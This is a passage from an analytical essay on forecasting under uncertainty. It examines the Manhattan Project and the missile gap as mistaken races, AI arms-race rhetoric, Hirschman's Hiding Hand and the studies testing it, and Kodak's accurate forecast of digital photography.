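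The Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, according to Popp and colleagues. But one paper caught the attention of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In March 1944 he wrote to a security officer that the paper, taken at face value, showed that the Germans did not know a decisive point, but that they might be feigning ignorance. Fuchs had raised the same possibility about another paper in 1941.

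This was a real difficulty, because a government hiding a bomb project would want its physicists to look idle. Suppose that the chance of a serious German project was 40%, that the journals would certainly look innocent if there was none, and that Germany would have managed to make them look innocent a quarter of the time if there was one. After reading them, the chance is

(0.40 × 0.25) / (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60) = 14%.

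The numbers are made up, but they show how honest analysts could find the journals reassuring and still be worried.

Stronger evidence came in November 1944, when Alsos, an American mission searching Europe for German nuclear research, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found what HistoryNet calls a "large trove of interesting papers", including correspondence with Heisenberg, and concluded that Germany had no meaningful weapons programme. In April 1945 American troops found Heisenberg's last experiment, a small test reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

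### Starting the project

The United States committed itself in two steps. Einstein's letter led to a poorly funded committee. By Ord's figures, the government spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Roosevelt approved the larger effort in October 1941, after the British report, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

The first step was easy to justify, since it cost little and bought information. The second depends on the action threshold. Suppose that a German monopoly on the bomb would have done $200 billion of damage, and that an American bomb would have prevented half of it by deterring Germany from using its own. With p as the probability of a German bomb, spending $2 billion was worthwhile when

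p × 100 > 2, or p > 2%.

A physicist who had read the journals and still put the chance at 14% should have gone ahead.

But the project also brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. If that added an expected $30 billion of harm, the threshold would rise to 32%, and the evidence in the journals would have been enough to change the decision. People who agreed about Germany could therefore disagree about the project if they differed on how dangerous the weapon itself was. Given how little anyone knew in 1942 and how bad a Nazi monopoly would have been, starting still looks like a good decision. The Americans' main lapse was failing to read the German journals carefully, which would have cost almost nothing.

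Einstein later called the letter his greatest mistake, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) quotes him as saying that he would not have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would fail. He could not have known that in 1939, so his remark is not a criticism of what he did then.

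### Continuing after the German threat had gone

Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the Manhattan Project was so large and costly that there was "no question but to continue". Money already spent is not a reason to continue, but because only the remaining cost matters, it can make sense to finish a project at odds that would not have justified starting it. If $1.5 billion of the $2 billion had been spent, then on the first calculation above, the remaining $0.5 billion would have been worth spending at any chance of a German bomb over 0.5%.

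After Strasbourg, however, the chance of a German bomb before Germany's defeat was close to zero, so the project needed another purpose. Ending the war with Japan was one, and strength against the Soviet Union was another. Either might have been a good reason, but many of the scientists had joined for a different one. Both purposes also needed a justification other than deterrence, because neither country had a serious bomb programme.

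Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, was apparently the only scientist to leave because the German threat had gone. *Rotblat Account*, from an essay he wrote about forty years later, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, since the Soviets were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. He also concluded, as anyone at Los Alamos could have, that if the Americans were taking so long with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave.

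The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief conceded it was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. His official reason for leaving was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the nuclear danger.

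Rotblat asked his colleagues, before and after he left, why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of the reasons his colleagues gave, only the hope of saving lives was a serious argument for staying.

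The project had no equivalent of the question Russell Alexander asked in 1976 about when to stop and stockpile. In 1942 many of the physicists would probably have said that proof that Germany was not building a bomb would change their minds. When the proof arrived, only one man acted on it, and he had to keep quiet about his reasons.

### Using the bomb

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The decision to bomb Japan depended on other forecasts, chiefly of how long Japan would keep fighting and how many people would die in an invasion. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition, organized by Szilárd, asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The petition never reached him. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Japan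 announced its surrender on 15 August.

On one reading, the bomb shortened the war and prevented an invasion that would have killed even more people. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, so it is hard to tell how much the bombs contributed to ending the war. On the other reading, the project mainly brought forward a nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, helped by espionage in the American programme, and might have taken much longer without an American bomb to copy.

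We cannot tell from the mistake about Germany which reading is right. If Heisenberg had run a huge project that failed in 1944, the Allied forecast would have been correct, but the bombing of Japan and the arms race could have happened just as they did. To judge the result, we have to ask what would have happened without an American bomb in 1945. A better estimate of Germany's programme in 1942 might have changed whether the United States built a bomb, but it would not help us answer that question.

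### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American experts began to fear a "missile gap" that would let the Soviets destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation at the time, later wrote in his memoir that in the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961.

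The evidence for these numbers was thin. A joint intelligence estimate of August 1960, published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, acknowledges that analysts had not positively identified any operational launch sites apart from test facilities. They relied partly on what Soviet planners had reason to want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Officials in 1976 made much the same mistake when they did not change their estimate after a summer without swine flu.

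In September 1961, new intelligence sharply lowered US estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) puts the force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force still argued for about 50. Ellsberg remembered the new estimate as exactly four missiles, which does not match the published text but was probably closer to the truth. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) says the Soviets deployed only four launchers for their first type of ICBM. The United States had about 40 operational ICBMs in 1961.

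| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 700 |
| Director of Central Intelligence, August 1960 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 75–125 |
| *Later estimate of the force in October 1963* | *105–120* |

The American build-up continued. In December 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told NATO that the number of warheads on alert had more than doubled in 24 months, a period that began after the correction (*McNamara Report NATO 1963*). By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 missile launchers on submarines (McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, 1967).

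There was a reason for some of this even without a gap. In 1961 nearly all American nuclear forces were on fixed, unprotected bases, so moving missiles into silos and submarines made sense even against a small Soviet force. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* also argues against a minimal deterrent, because a larger force could hit Soviet military targets if deterrence failed and would better protect allies. The correction should nevertheless have weakened the case for building quickly and in very large numbers, but McNamara was still planning for a "worst plausible case" in 1967.

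The Soviets did build a large force later. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, more than the 514 to 582 in the 1965 intelligence estimate. The American build-up may have provoked the Soviet one, in which case the false alarm helped create the danger it warned of. Or the Soviets may always have meant to expand once they had a better missile, as the analysts believed in 1961.

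### Belfield's argument and the AI race

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, used these two cases to warn AI researchers about mistaken races. He thinks the atomic scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly calls them "surely right" to lead the effort in 1942. Belfield finds it striking that learning the truth in 1944 and 1961 stopped neither build-up. He advises experts to make sure a rival really is racing, to be wary of secrecy, and to remember that governments need their help.

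The war with Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union were new reasons for continuing the bomb project, so carrying on was arguably not just a failure to update. But continuing for new reasons should have involved a new decision, and secrecy made it hard for the scientists to debate one.

Belfield's advice is also stricter than his verdict on 1942. He says people should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they join or promote a sprint themselves. The atomic scientists had grounds for fear but not for high confidence, so under this rule they should have waited. When the possible loss is enormous, acting can be justified at much lower confidence. Starting when the odds of a rival sprint are modest, and agreeing in advance what evidence would end the project, would fit his own account better.

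Two mistaken races also do not show that people usually overestimate their rivals, and Belfield says he did not mean to claim that they do. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. In a dissertation on atomic intelligence, Houghton asks why an effort that had worked so well against Germany failed so completely against the Soviets. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) records that in 1942 German scientists correctly told officials that the Americans were apparently working on atomic weapons, but Germany still did not start a large programme.

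Similar claims about China are now part of the debate over American controls on AI chip exports. The Bulletin article criticizes talk of an "AI gap", noting that in 2022 the United States and its allies led in semiconductors, influential research and skilled researchers. It also cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so push its rivals into expensive imitation. Belfield suggests tracking government spending, where computing power is located and how it is used, and whether leading researchers stop publishing. Peierls learned a lot from similar clues, although he could not rule out deception.

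Ord also draws lessons for AI from the atomic bomb, but he notes that AI is not itself a weapon, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that several companies may be competing instead of a few governments. A company that learns its rival is further behind than expected may still have commercial reasons to hurry.

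## Projects begun because planners underestimated them

In 1976 and in both arms races, officials acted because they overestimated a danger. People also take on projects because they underestimate how hard the work will be. The economist Albert Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, argued that this mistake can be lucky. After visiting 11 development projects financed by the World Bank, he came to think that planners often underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them. When the two errors are similar in size, they offset each other, and people complete worthwhile projects that they would have refused if they had foreseen the difficulties. He called this the Hiding Hand, after Adam Smith's invisible hand.

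### The Karnaphuli paper mill

Hirschman's main example is a pulp and paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. It opened in 1953 to use the bamboo forests upstream. Soon after 1959, the bamboo variety that supplied about 85% of its raw material flowered and died. This happens only once every 50 to 70 years, so botanists knew little about it, and Hirschman thought the planners probably could not have foreseen it. The dead bamboo was useless for pulp because it fell apart on the way down the river, and new shoots would take years to reach a usable size.

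The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they set up an organization to collect bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, where the waterways made transport cheap. They also cut other timber nearby and got permission to test faster-growing species on six square miles. Hirschman expected the mill to end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended. If the planners had known about the trouble ahead, he argued, they would probably never have started the project.

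Building the mill was a reasonable decision if nobody could have predicted the flowering. But a prediction would not necessarily have done harm. Planners who knew about the flowering could still have built the mill and lined up other supplies in advance, although Hirschman assumes they would have refused to build. As with the swine flu vaccine, there were more options than going ahead or stopping.

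The rescue did not last either. The mill lost money throughout the 1970s, according to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who studies very large projects and became Hirschman's chief critic. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, he adds that a steel mill in Colombia, another project Hirschman had admired, became a financial disaster.

### How two errors can offset each other

Part of the idea came from the economic historian John Sawyer. He noticed that some successful American ventures of the early 19th century began only because their promoters badly underestimated the cost, and succeeded because the promoters underestimated demand by at least as much. Sawyer did not explain why the two mistakes should go together, but Hirschman offered a psychological reason. Creativity always comes as a surprise, so people cannot count on it and leave it out of their estimates. A planner who foresees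 every problem but none of the solutions will turn down projects that would have worked.

Suppose a dam would cost 150 and bring benefits of 180 once its engineers had solved the problems they met. Its planners don't account for this problem-solving, so they expect benefits of only 120. They also underestimate the cost, at 100, so they build the dam. Correcting only the cost forecast would lead them to reject it and miss a gain of 30.

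But the same planners might face another dam that looks identical on paper, with an expected cost of 100 and expected benefits of 120, and really costs 150 and brings 90. Their optimism about costs would then lose them 60. If q is the share of such projects that resemble the good dam, underestimating the cost helps on average only when

q × 30 > (1 − q) × 60, or q > 67%.

The numbers are made up, but they show that a few examples of successful projects can't settle the question. We also need to know how many projects turned out badly.

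Hirschman also thought it mattered when trouble appeared, because people who discover a problem early can still walk away, while people who have committed money and prestige will work hard to save the project. He compared two British colonial ventures in East Africa that began at the same time and met similar financial trouble. Officials abandoned the Groundnut Scheme after a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda survived, and when the industry it was meant to serve did not arrive, its managers built lines to sell the power to Kenya and to smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman conceded that the station's survival did not show that building it had been a good investment. It can make sense to finish a project that was not worth starting, as with the Manhattan Project.

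He also admitted that people have to be "rather lucky" for the mechanism to work for them. He saw it as a crutch for planners with little experience, who should learn to judge risks properly and give it up as soon as they could.

### Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Later writers extended it to underestimating costs and overestimating benefits. On this view, planners miss the difficulties, as Hirschman said, but they also expect more benefits than the project delivers.

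In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Flyvbjerg and Sunstein investigated which pattern is more common. Sunstein had written an admiring foreword to a new edition of Hirschman's book. Their data covered 2,062 roads, railways, dams and other large projects in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They measured cost overruns by dividing the actual construction cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusted for inflation. They measured benefit overruns by dividing actual use, such as traffic on a road or electricity from a power station, by estimated use, normally in the first year.

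On average, projects cost 1.39 times their estimates and delivered 0.90 times the expected benefits. Dams cost almost twice as much as planned. Railways attracted 66% of the passengers planners had forecast.

The researchers had figures for both costs and benefits for only 327 projects, and for most projects they had just one or the other. In 22% of the 327, the benefit ratio was higher than the cost ratio, the pattern they took Hirschman to predict. In the other 78% it was the same or lower, which they called the Malevolent Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg used the same data in his own paper and rounded 78% to 80%.

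This is strong evidence against Hirschman's suggestion that he had found a "general principle of action", but it does not show that 78% of the projects were mistakes. Comparing the two ratios tests whether a project gave better value for money than its planners had forecast. Suppose a railway was expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but cost 130 and brought 180. It would belong with the 78%, although it produced a gain of 50. A project with the average cost overrun (39%) and benefit shortfall (10%) would still break even if its planners had forecast benefits of about 1.54 times its forecast cost (1.39/0.90).

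The 22% is also an imperfect count of Hirschman's cases. It would include a bridge that came in on budget and carried slightly more traffic than expected, even though its planners had overlooked no difficulties.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also tested whether planners learn from their troubles, as Hirschman had hoped. Across 1,271 projects they found no clear change in cost overruns over time, and benefit shortfalls grew by about 0.5% a year. But Hirschman was writing about planners who gain confidence from their own projects, and comparing different planners across 104 countries and most of a century does little to test this.

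### Ika's reply

Lavagnon Ika, a professor of project management at the University of Ottawa, accused Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man. In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) objected that Flyvbjerg's test ignored a project's lifetime costs and benefits, its unintended effects, and the problem-solving that had originally interested Hirschman. He proposed judging a project's management separately from its success. A badly managed project that succeeds anyway fits the Hiding Hand, while one that also fails fits the planning fallacy.

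In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, 13% (about 21) fitted Hirschman's Hiding Hand and 3% (about 5) fitted the planning fallacy. Ika concluded that the Hiding Hand prevails. It was the more common of the two, but roughly five projects in six fitted neither description.

Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that Ika's data came from memory. Ika had asked World Bank supervisors to recall a project they knew and rate its performance on a seven-point scale. People tend to remember results as better than they were, and supervisors have an interest in their projects looking good. Flyvbjerg also objected that Ika counted three of the seven points as failure and four as success, so even random answers would look favourable.

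The scale explains little of Ika's result. If supervisors had marked both management and success at random on such a scale, about 24% of the projects would have fitted the Hiding Hand and 18% the planning fallacy, a ratio of 4 to 3, whereas Ika found about 4 to 1. The problem with memory is more serious, because supervisors who could choose which project to recall may well have passed over their worst ones.

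To address the missing benefits, Flyvbjerg cited Roger Vickerman's review of transport projects, which found that wider economic effects, where they exist, typically add 10–20%. Raising the average benefit ratio of 0.90 by 20% gives only 1.08, well short of the 1.39 for costs. Flyvbjerg also defended the use of first-year figures, arguing that projects that fall short in their first year usually continue to do so. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it had 45% of the train passengers forecast for its opening year. These answers are reasonable for transport but less convincing for an irrigation scheme whose main effect may be on how people farm.

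Flyvbjerg and Ika agreed on more than their tone suggests. Flyvbjerg accepted that the Hiding Hand exists and estimated that it occurs in about a fifth of projects. Ika accepted that Hirschman had studied too few projects, and called the Karnaphuli mill "a disastrous development failure".

### The World Bank's dams

In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams (2023) estimated benefits over a dam's whole life instead of using first-year use. They studied 43 hydroelectric dams completed between 1977 and 2015, and valued each dam's electricity at what it would have cost to build and run fuel-burning power stations to produce the same amount over 40 years. They counted a dam as a success if its benefits exceeded its costs after discounting for time, and as over budget if its cost exceeded the estimate by more than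 about 10%.

| | Dams | Share | Total gain or loss (2016 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget but worth more than it cost (benign pattern) | 14 | 33% | +$11.259 billion |
| Over budget and worth less than it cost (harmful pattern) | 9 | 21% | −$2.335 billion |
| On budget and worth more than it cost | 18 | 42% | +$11.221 billion |
| On budget but worth less than it cost | 2 | 5% | −$0.125 billion |

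They conclude that developing countries short of electricity have some reason to go ahead with promising dams before anyone has measured every risk.

The dollar totals are good evidence that the dams were worth building, but much weaker evidence that planners had to underestimate the costs for them to be built. Hirschman's argument only works if planners would have refused a project had they known its true cost. A rough check is to compare the published figures for each of the 14 benign dams' actual cost and forecast benefits. For ten dams, the forecast benefits still exceeded the actual cost, so an accurate cost estimate would not have changed the decision. It would have stopped only the other four, two of them by a margin of about 1%.

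The best of the four is the Yantan dam in China. Its planners expected it to cost $471 million and bring benefits of $561 million, but it cost $858 million and brought $2,104 million. If they had forecast the cost correctly but still underestimated the benefits, they would have turned down a gain of more than $1.2 billion. Yantan is the clearest example in the data of forecasting errors that offset each other, though not necessarily of ingenuity. Because the researchers valued the dams by the fuel they saved, higher fuel prices could raise a dam's benefits without anyone solving a problem.

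Together the four dams gained about $1.8 billion. Colombia's Guavio dam alone lost almost as much, $1.7 billion, after costing 2.45 times its estimate. With an accurate cost estimate, planners would not have built Guavio unless they expected more than twice the benefits it delivered. On this evidence, underestimating the costs probably did about as much harm as good.

### Why the samples disagree

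Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a success.

| Study | Projects | What counts as the benign pattern | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Sunstein | 327 large projects | Benefits did better against their forecast than costs did against theirs | 22% | 78% |
| Ika | 161 World Bank projects | Supervisors recall poor management but a successful project | 13% | 3% |
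| Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams | 43 World Bank dams | Over budget but worth more than it cost | 33% | 21% |

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein put every project into one of two groups, while the other studies also allow for projects that went to plan. Seven of the 14 benign dams would fail Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's test, because their benefits did not exceed the forecast by as much as their costs did. But many of the dams that stayed on budget would pass it. In all, at least 16 of the 43 dams (37%) had a higher benefit ratio than cost ratio, compared with 18% of the 78 dams in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's own data. So the World Bank's dams seem to have done better, or at least they look better when researchers count 40 years of benefits instead of one.

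The choice of lender may be part of the reason. Parra López finds that international development banks estimate the costs and benefits of infrastructure fairly accurately, with little sign of optimism, whereas studies of national governments have found many unprofitable projects. He attributes this accuracy to the banks keeping appraisal separate from a project's promoters and checking the estimates afterwards. Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams likewise warn that poorly appraised dams might show the opposite of their result.

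Even World Bank staff are often too optimistic. Ika and Feeny (2022), in *Optimism Bias and World Bank Project Performance*, examined more than 2,800 of the bank's projects and found that about 60% had been prone to optimism bias. Optimism was associated with a 17–20% lower chance of a satisfactory rating. Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams mistake that figure for the share of projects that failed, and so take it as support for Hirschman.

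The benign share in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data also varied by project type, from 17% for railways to 38% for bridges, excluding four bus systems, none of which qualified. The data included only 16 bridges, so the bridge figure could easily be far off.

### The successes people remember

Hirschman's sample was biased towards successes. Flyvbjerg, drawing on the work of Hirschman's biographer, reports that many of the managers Hirschman interviewed told him their projects had failed. When a colleague pointed out that his analysis was one-sided, Hirschman admitted in private that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes", but he did not tell his readers. Choosing cases by their outcome makes it impossible to learn from them how common that outcome is.

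People can also end up hearing mostly about the successes without anyone intending it. Owen Falls went on producing electricity, while the Groundnut Scheme left nothing behind to remind people of it. Suppose that 22 in 100 troubled projects end in a rescue, and that people later hear about 90% of the rescues but only 10% of the rest. They would then know of about 20 rescues and 8 other projects, and would reasonably but wrongly conclude that troubled projects usually turn out well.

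Fame is also a poor guide to whether a project paid. Denmark's Great Belt bridge ran 45% over budget but was used 90% more than planned, so it fits Hirschman's account. The Channel Tunnel is just as easy to admire, because passengers enjoy a fast service and have no reason to think about the investors who lost their money. But its construction cost 80% more than planned, and its revenues were half the forecast. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* quotes Flyvbjerg's figure of $17.8 billion for the total loss to the British economy.

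### How often ignorance helps

The evidence supports Hirschman's mechanism in a minority of projects. The benign share ranged from 13% to 33% across the three studies, but these figures include projects that planners would have approved anyway. Four of the 43 dams (9%) turned out to be worth building even though an accurate cost estimate would have stopped them. That sample is too small to generalize to roads or software, and nobody seems to have made a similar check on a larger one.

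All three studies also leave out projects that planners turned down. Some of those would have succeeded, so the studies don't measure what is lost through excessive caution, which was Hirschman's main worry. Measuring that loss would require a study of rejected proposals, with some way of estimating how they would have turned out.

Ignorance is still not a sensible policy, because planners cannot choose to overlook only the difficulties they will later solve. Officials who know the true cost can hide it from the public, but then they have not underestimated it. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, defended a transit terminal that was about $300 million over budget by writing that "the first budget is really just a down payment". Voters who learn this only afterwards had no chance to decide whether the terminal was worth its real price.

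Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams object to correcting only the cost estimate. They argue that raising it in line with past overruns, while ignoring how far benefits might differ from their forecasts, leads planners to abandon good dams. Yantan's planners needed better forecasts of both the benefits and the cost. Where nobody can make such forecasts, Hirschman himself recommended starting with a pilot project, as Uruguay did to improve its pastures. The work proved far harder than expected, but the researchers were free to experiment, and the methods they found spread to a large group of farmers.

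## Kodak's accurate forecast of digital photography

In the early 1980s, researchers at the Eastman Kodak Company warned that digital photography could replace film. Kodak still filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Hirschman's planners, by contrast, did well when they failed to foresee trouble. The record supports a more favorable view of Kodak's managers than the común account, which treats the company as a standard example of a dominant firm that would not adapt.

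George Eastman introduced the first Kodak camera in 1888. He sold cameras cheaply and made his money on film, estimating that each camera would use at least twenty spools. The company still followed this business model in the 1980s, when it employed more than 145,000 people.

### The forecast and what happened

In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera. It recorded 10,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film holds the equivalent of about 10 million. Managers decided not to sell it because the pictures were poor, the cost was high, and they doubted that people wanted to look at photographs on a television. In August 1981 Sony showed a prototype electronic camera, the Mavica, in Tokyo, and Kodak's senior managers had to take the idea seriously.

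Vincent Barabba led Kodak's market research at the time, after running the 1980 US census. He covers his Kodak years in a chapter of *The Decision Loom* (2011). His team studied when digital photography would displace film and concluded that the threat was real but that the company had roughly ten years to prepare. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) report in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* that as early as 1978, Kodak also expected digital technology to replace film in the 2000s.

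*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a published study by the same two business historians, gives most of the dates needed to check these forecasts.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Kodak launches a professional digital camera line at $20,000–25,000 and sells 974 by 1994 |
| 1994 | Apple launches the QuickTake 100, which Kodak designed and made, and sells 80,000 in the first year |
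| 1999 | Worldwide sales of digital cameras pass a million a year |
| 2001 | Film sales begin to fall |
| 2002 | Digital cameras outsell film cameras |
| 2003 | Kodak's digital photography business breaks even for the first time |
| 2004–05 | Kodak sells more digital cameras in the United States than anyone else |
| 2007 | Apple launches the iPhone |

Film therefore had about twenty good years left in 1981. Barabba's team were right if they meant that Kodak had at least ten years, but if they meant that film would give way around 1991, they were a decade too early and the 1978 forecast was much closer. Once the change began, it was very fast. According to R&D World, Americans bought 19.7 million film cameras in 2000 and 280,000 in 2009.

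The difference between ten years and twenty was expensive for Kodak. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, recalled that "we thought that digital would come fast", and that Kodak needed an interim strategy when digital did not. Its digital division lost money waiting for customers. Ty Govatos, a Wall Street analyst, put the losses from what he called Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" at $200–400 million a year. Kodak might have lost less money under an executive who was more skeptical of the forecast.

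The forecast covered only when people would switch to digital. Kodak also needed to know who would make money from digital cameras and whether people would go on printing their pictures.

### The charge that managers ignored it

The harshest verdict on Kodak comes from a Harvard Business Review study of 750 large American business failures, which Business Today reprinted as *HBR exclusive* (2009). It lists Kodak among companies that stubbornly stayed the course. According to the study, executives had a detailed analysis of the digital threat by 1981 but could not give up prints and chemical processing, and made no big move into digital until the early 2000s. Film, chemicals and processing earned margins of 60%, compared with 15% for digital products.

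The article gets some of this wrong. Kodak built the first megapixel sensor in 1986 and was selling digital cameras to professionals by 1991. The article also treats the 1981 Mavica as a commercial product, but the first electronic still camera to go on sale was Canon's, in 1986. And a sample of only failures cannot show how often staying the course works, which is the reverse of Hirschman's sampling problem.

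The evidence better supports a milder charge, that Kodak used digital technology mainly to keep people using film. When someone asked the head of Sasson's division in the late 1970s whether work on the digital camera should continue, he answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Customers who used Kodak's Photo CD, launched in 1992, still took pictures on film but got back a disc of scans to view on television. Vinokurova and Kapoor say Kodak wanted the scans to be so sharp that buyers would find rivals' digital cameras unacceptable. Another product, Cineon, let film studios edit digitally while still shooting and distributing movies on film.

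Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, remembers the same attitude among its strategists. In 1990 he was chief engineer of a digital system that could deliver prints overnight anywhere in the continental United States from a hub in Ohio. He thought it would be easy to open the hub to people with Apple computers and later build a picture-sharing service around it. But he writes that the strategy was to grow digital only where it would not reduce film sales.

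Kamal Munir, a Cambridge academic who studied Kodak, thinks its leaders were in denial. In the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment*, he describes executives who ignored digital photography, then mocked it. They kept telling him that the first thing people rescue from a burning house is their photographs. Cambridge Judge Business School says executives disliked his analysis when they read it, as they were telling shareholders that Kodak was doing very well.

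However, what executives told outsiders is weak evidence of what they believed, because a company in denial would have said much the same things as one hiding what it expected. Kodak's managers avoided talking publicly about film's decline because they feared that shops would give Kodak's products less shelf space, which would have hastened the decline.

### Shih's explanation

The claim about shelf space comes from Willy Shih, who came to Kodak from Silicon Valley in 1997 and ran its consumer digital business until 2003. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he argues that senior managers knew what was coming and constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. Their problem was that nothing in digital photography could earn as much as film had.

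Film was profitable because it was hard to make. Kodak coated 60-inch rolls of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals as they moved at 300 feet a minute, then cut and packaged the film, all in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete. Digital cameras, by contrast, can be assembled from parts that any good engineer can buy. By the end of 1998, more than 70 firms were selling over 250 models. Kodak reached first place in the United States, but low prices kept any firm from earning much for long.

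Meanwhile, film became harder to make at a profit. Kodak had built its factories for enormous volumes, and film has a limited shelf life, so the company could not make a large batch and store it. Shih recalls that yearly sales of one type of film fell below a single production roll. Smaller batches cost more per unit, but dropping a product pushed its users, especially professionals, towards digital. Movie film covered much of the factories' overhead until cinemas changed to digital projection.

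Kodak then looked for an equivalent of film in digital photography and settled on printer ink. It launched inkjet printers in 2007, the year the iPhone came out. Smartphones soon made separate cameras unnecessary for most people and let them share pictures without printing them. The printer business needed cash while Kodak was also paying to close its film factories, and Kodak ran out of cash in 2012.

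Shih ran Kodak's digital business, so he has an obvious interest in this version. But much of it agrees with Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft, which drew on annual reports, company archives and interviews with 23 former Kodak managers and technologists. Shih was one of the 23, and many of the others also had reputations to protect, so the documents are stronger evidence than the interviews. In their 2023 draft, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, Vinokurova and Kapoor found "limited evidence of inertia". They are a little more cautious in the published study, where they accept that inertia probably influenced some decisions but deny that it alone can explain the failure.

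Shih and Waybright may both be right. Waybright left in 1997, the year Shih arrived, and his complaint is about earlier years. Kodak could have wasted chances in the early 1990s and had no good ones left by 2000.

### Three ways to waste a good forecast

An accurate forecast can fail to help because nobody acts on it, because the organisation's incentives discourage acting on it, or because no available option is good. Any of these could have led to Kodak's bankruptcy, so telling them apart requires other evidence. This list leaves out accurate models that lead to wrong decisions, as some have in fisheries.

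Kodak's budgets and products changed after 1981, so the company did act on the forecast. It developed sensors and image compression, made dozens of digital cameras, and set up a separate digital division in 1994. It also tried to depend less on photography. Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development of all kinds between 1966 and 2006, but without yearly figures for digital research, that total does not show whether digital got enough in the 1980s. *Learning by revisiting assumptions* (Barabba, 2018) describes a decision in that decade not to focus investment on digital technology, but Kodak could still have spent a good deal on it.

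Incentives are harder to assess, because protecting film was often in the company's interest. Take the margins of 60% and 15%, and suppose a customer spends $100 a year on photography either way. If Kodak persuades someone to go digital who would otherwise have stayed with film, it loses $45 of profit. If that person was about to buy a rival's digital camera, it gains $15. With q as the chance that the customer was leaving film anyway, the switch pays when

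q × 15 > (1 − q) × 45, or q > 75%.

In 1985 hardly any customers were about to leave, so a company that fully believed its own forecast would still have pushed film, but by 2002 a great many customers were leaving or about to. This calculation ignores what Kodak could learn by starting early, which would lower the threshold, and the cost of developing cameras, which would raise it. But it shows why high margins do not by themselves prove that Kodak's incentives were bad. The University of Rochester quotes one observer asking why a Kodak manager in the 1980s with such margins would "even think about doing digital". That was a fair question about selling cameras to the public for most of that decade.

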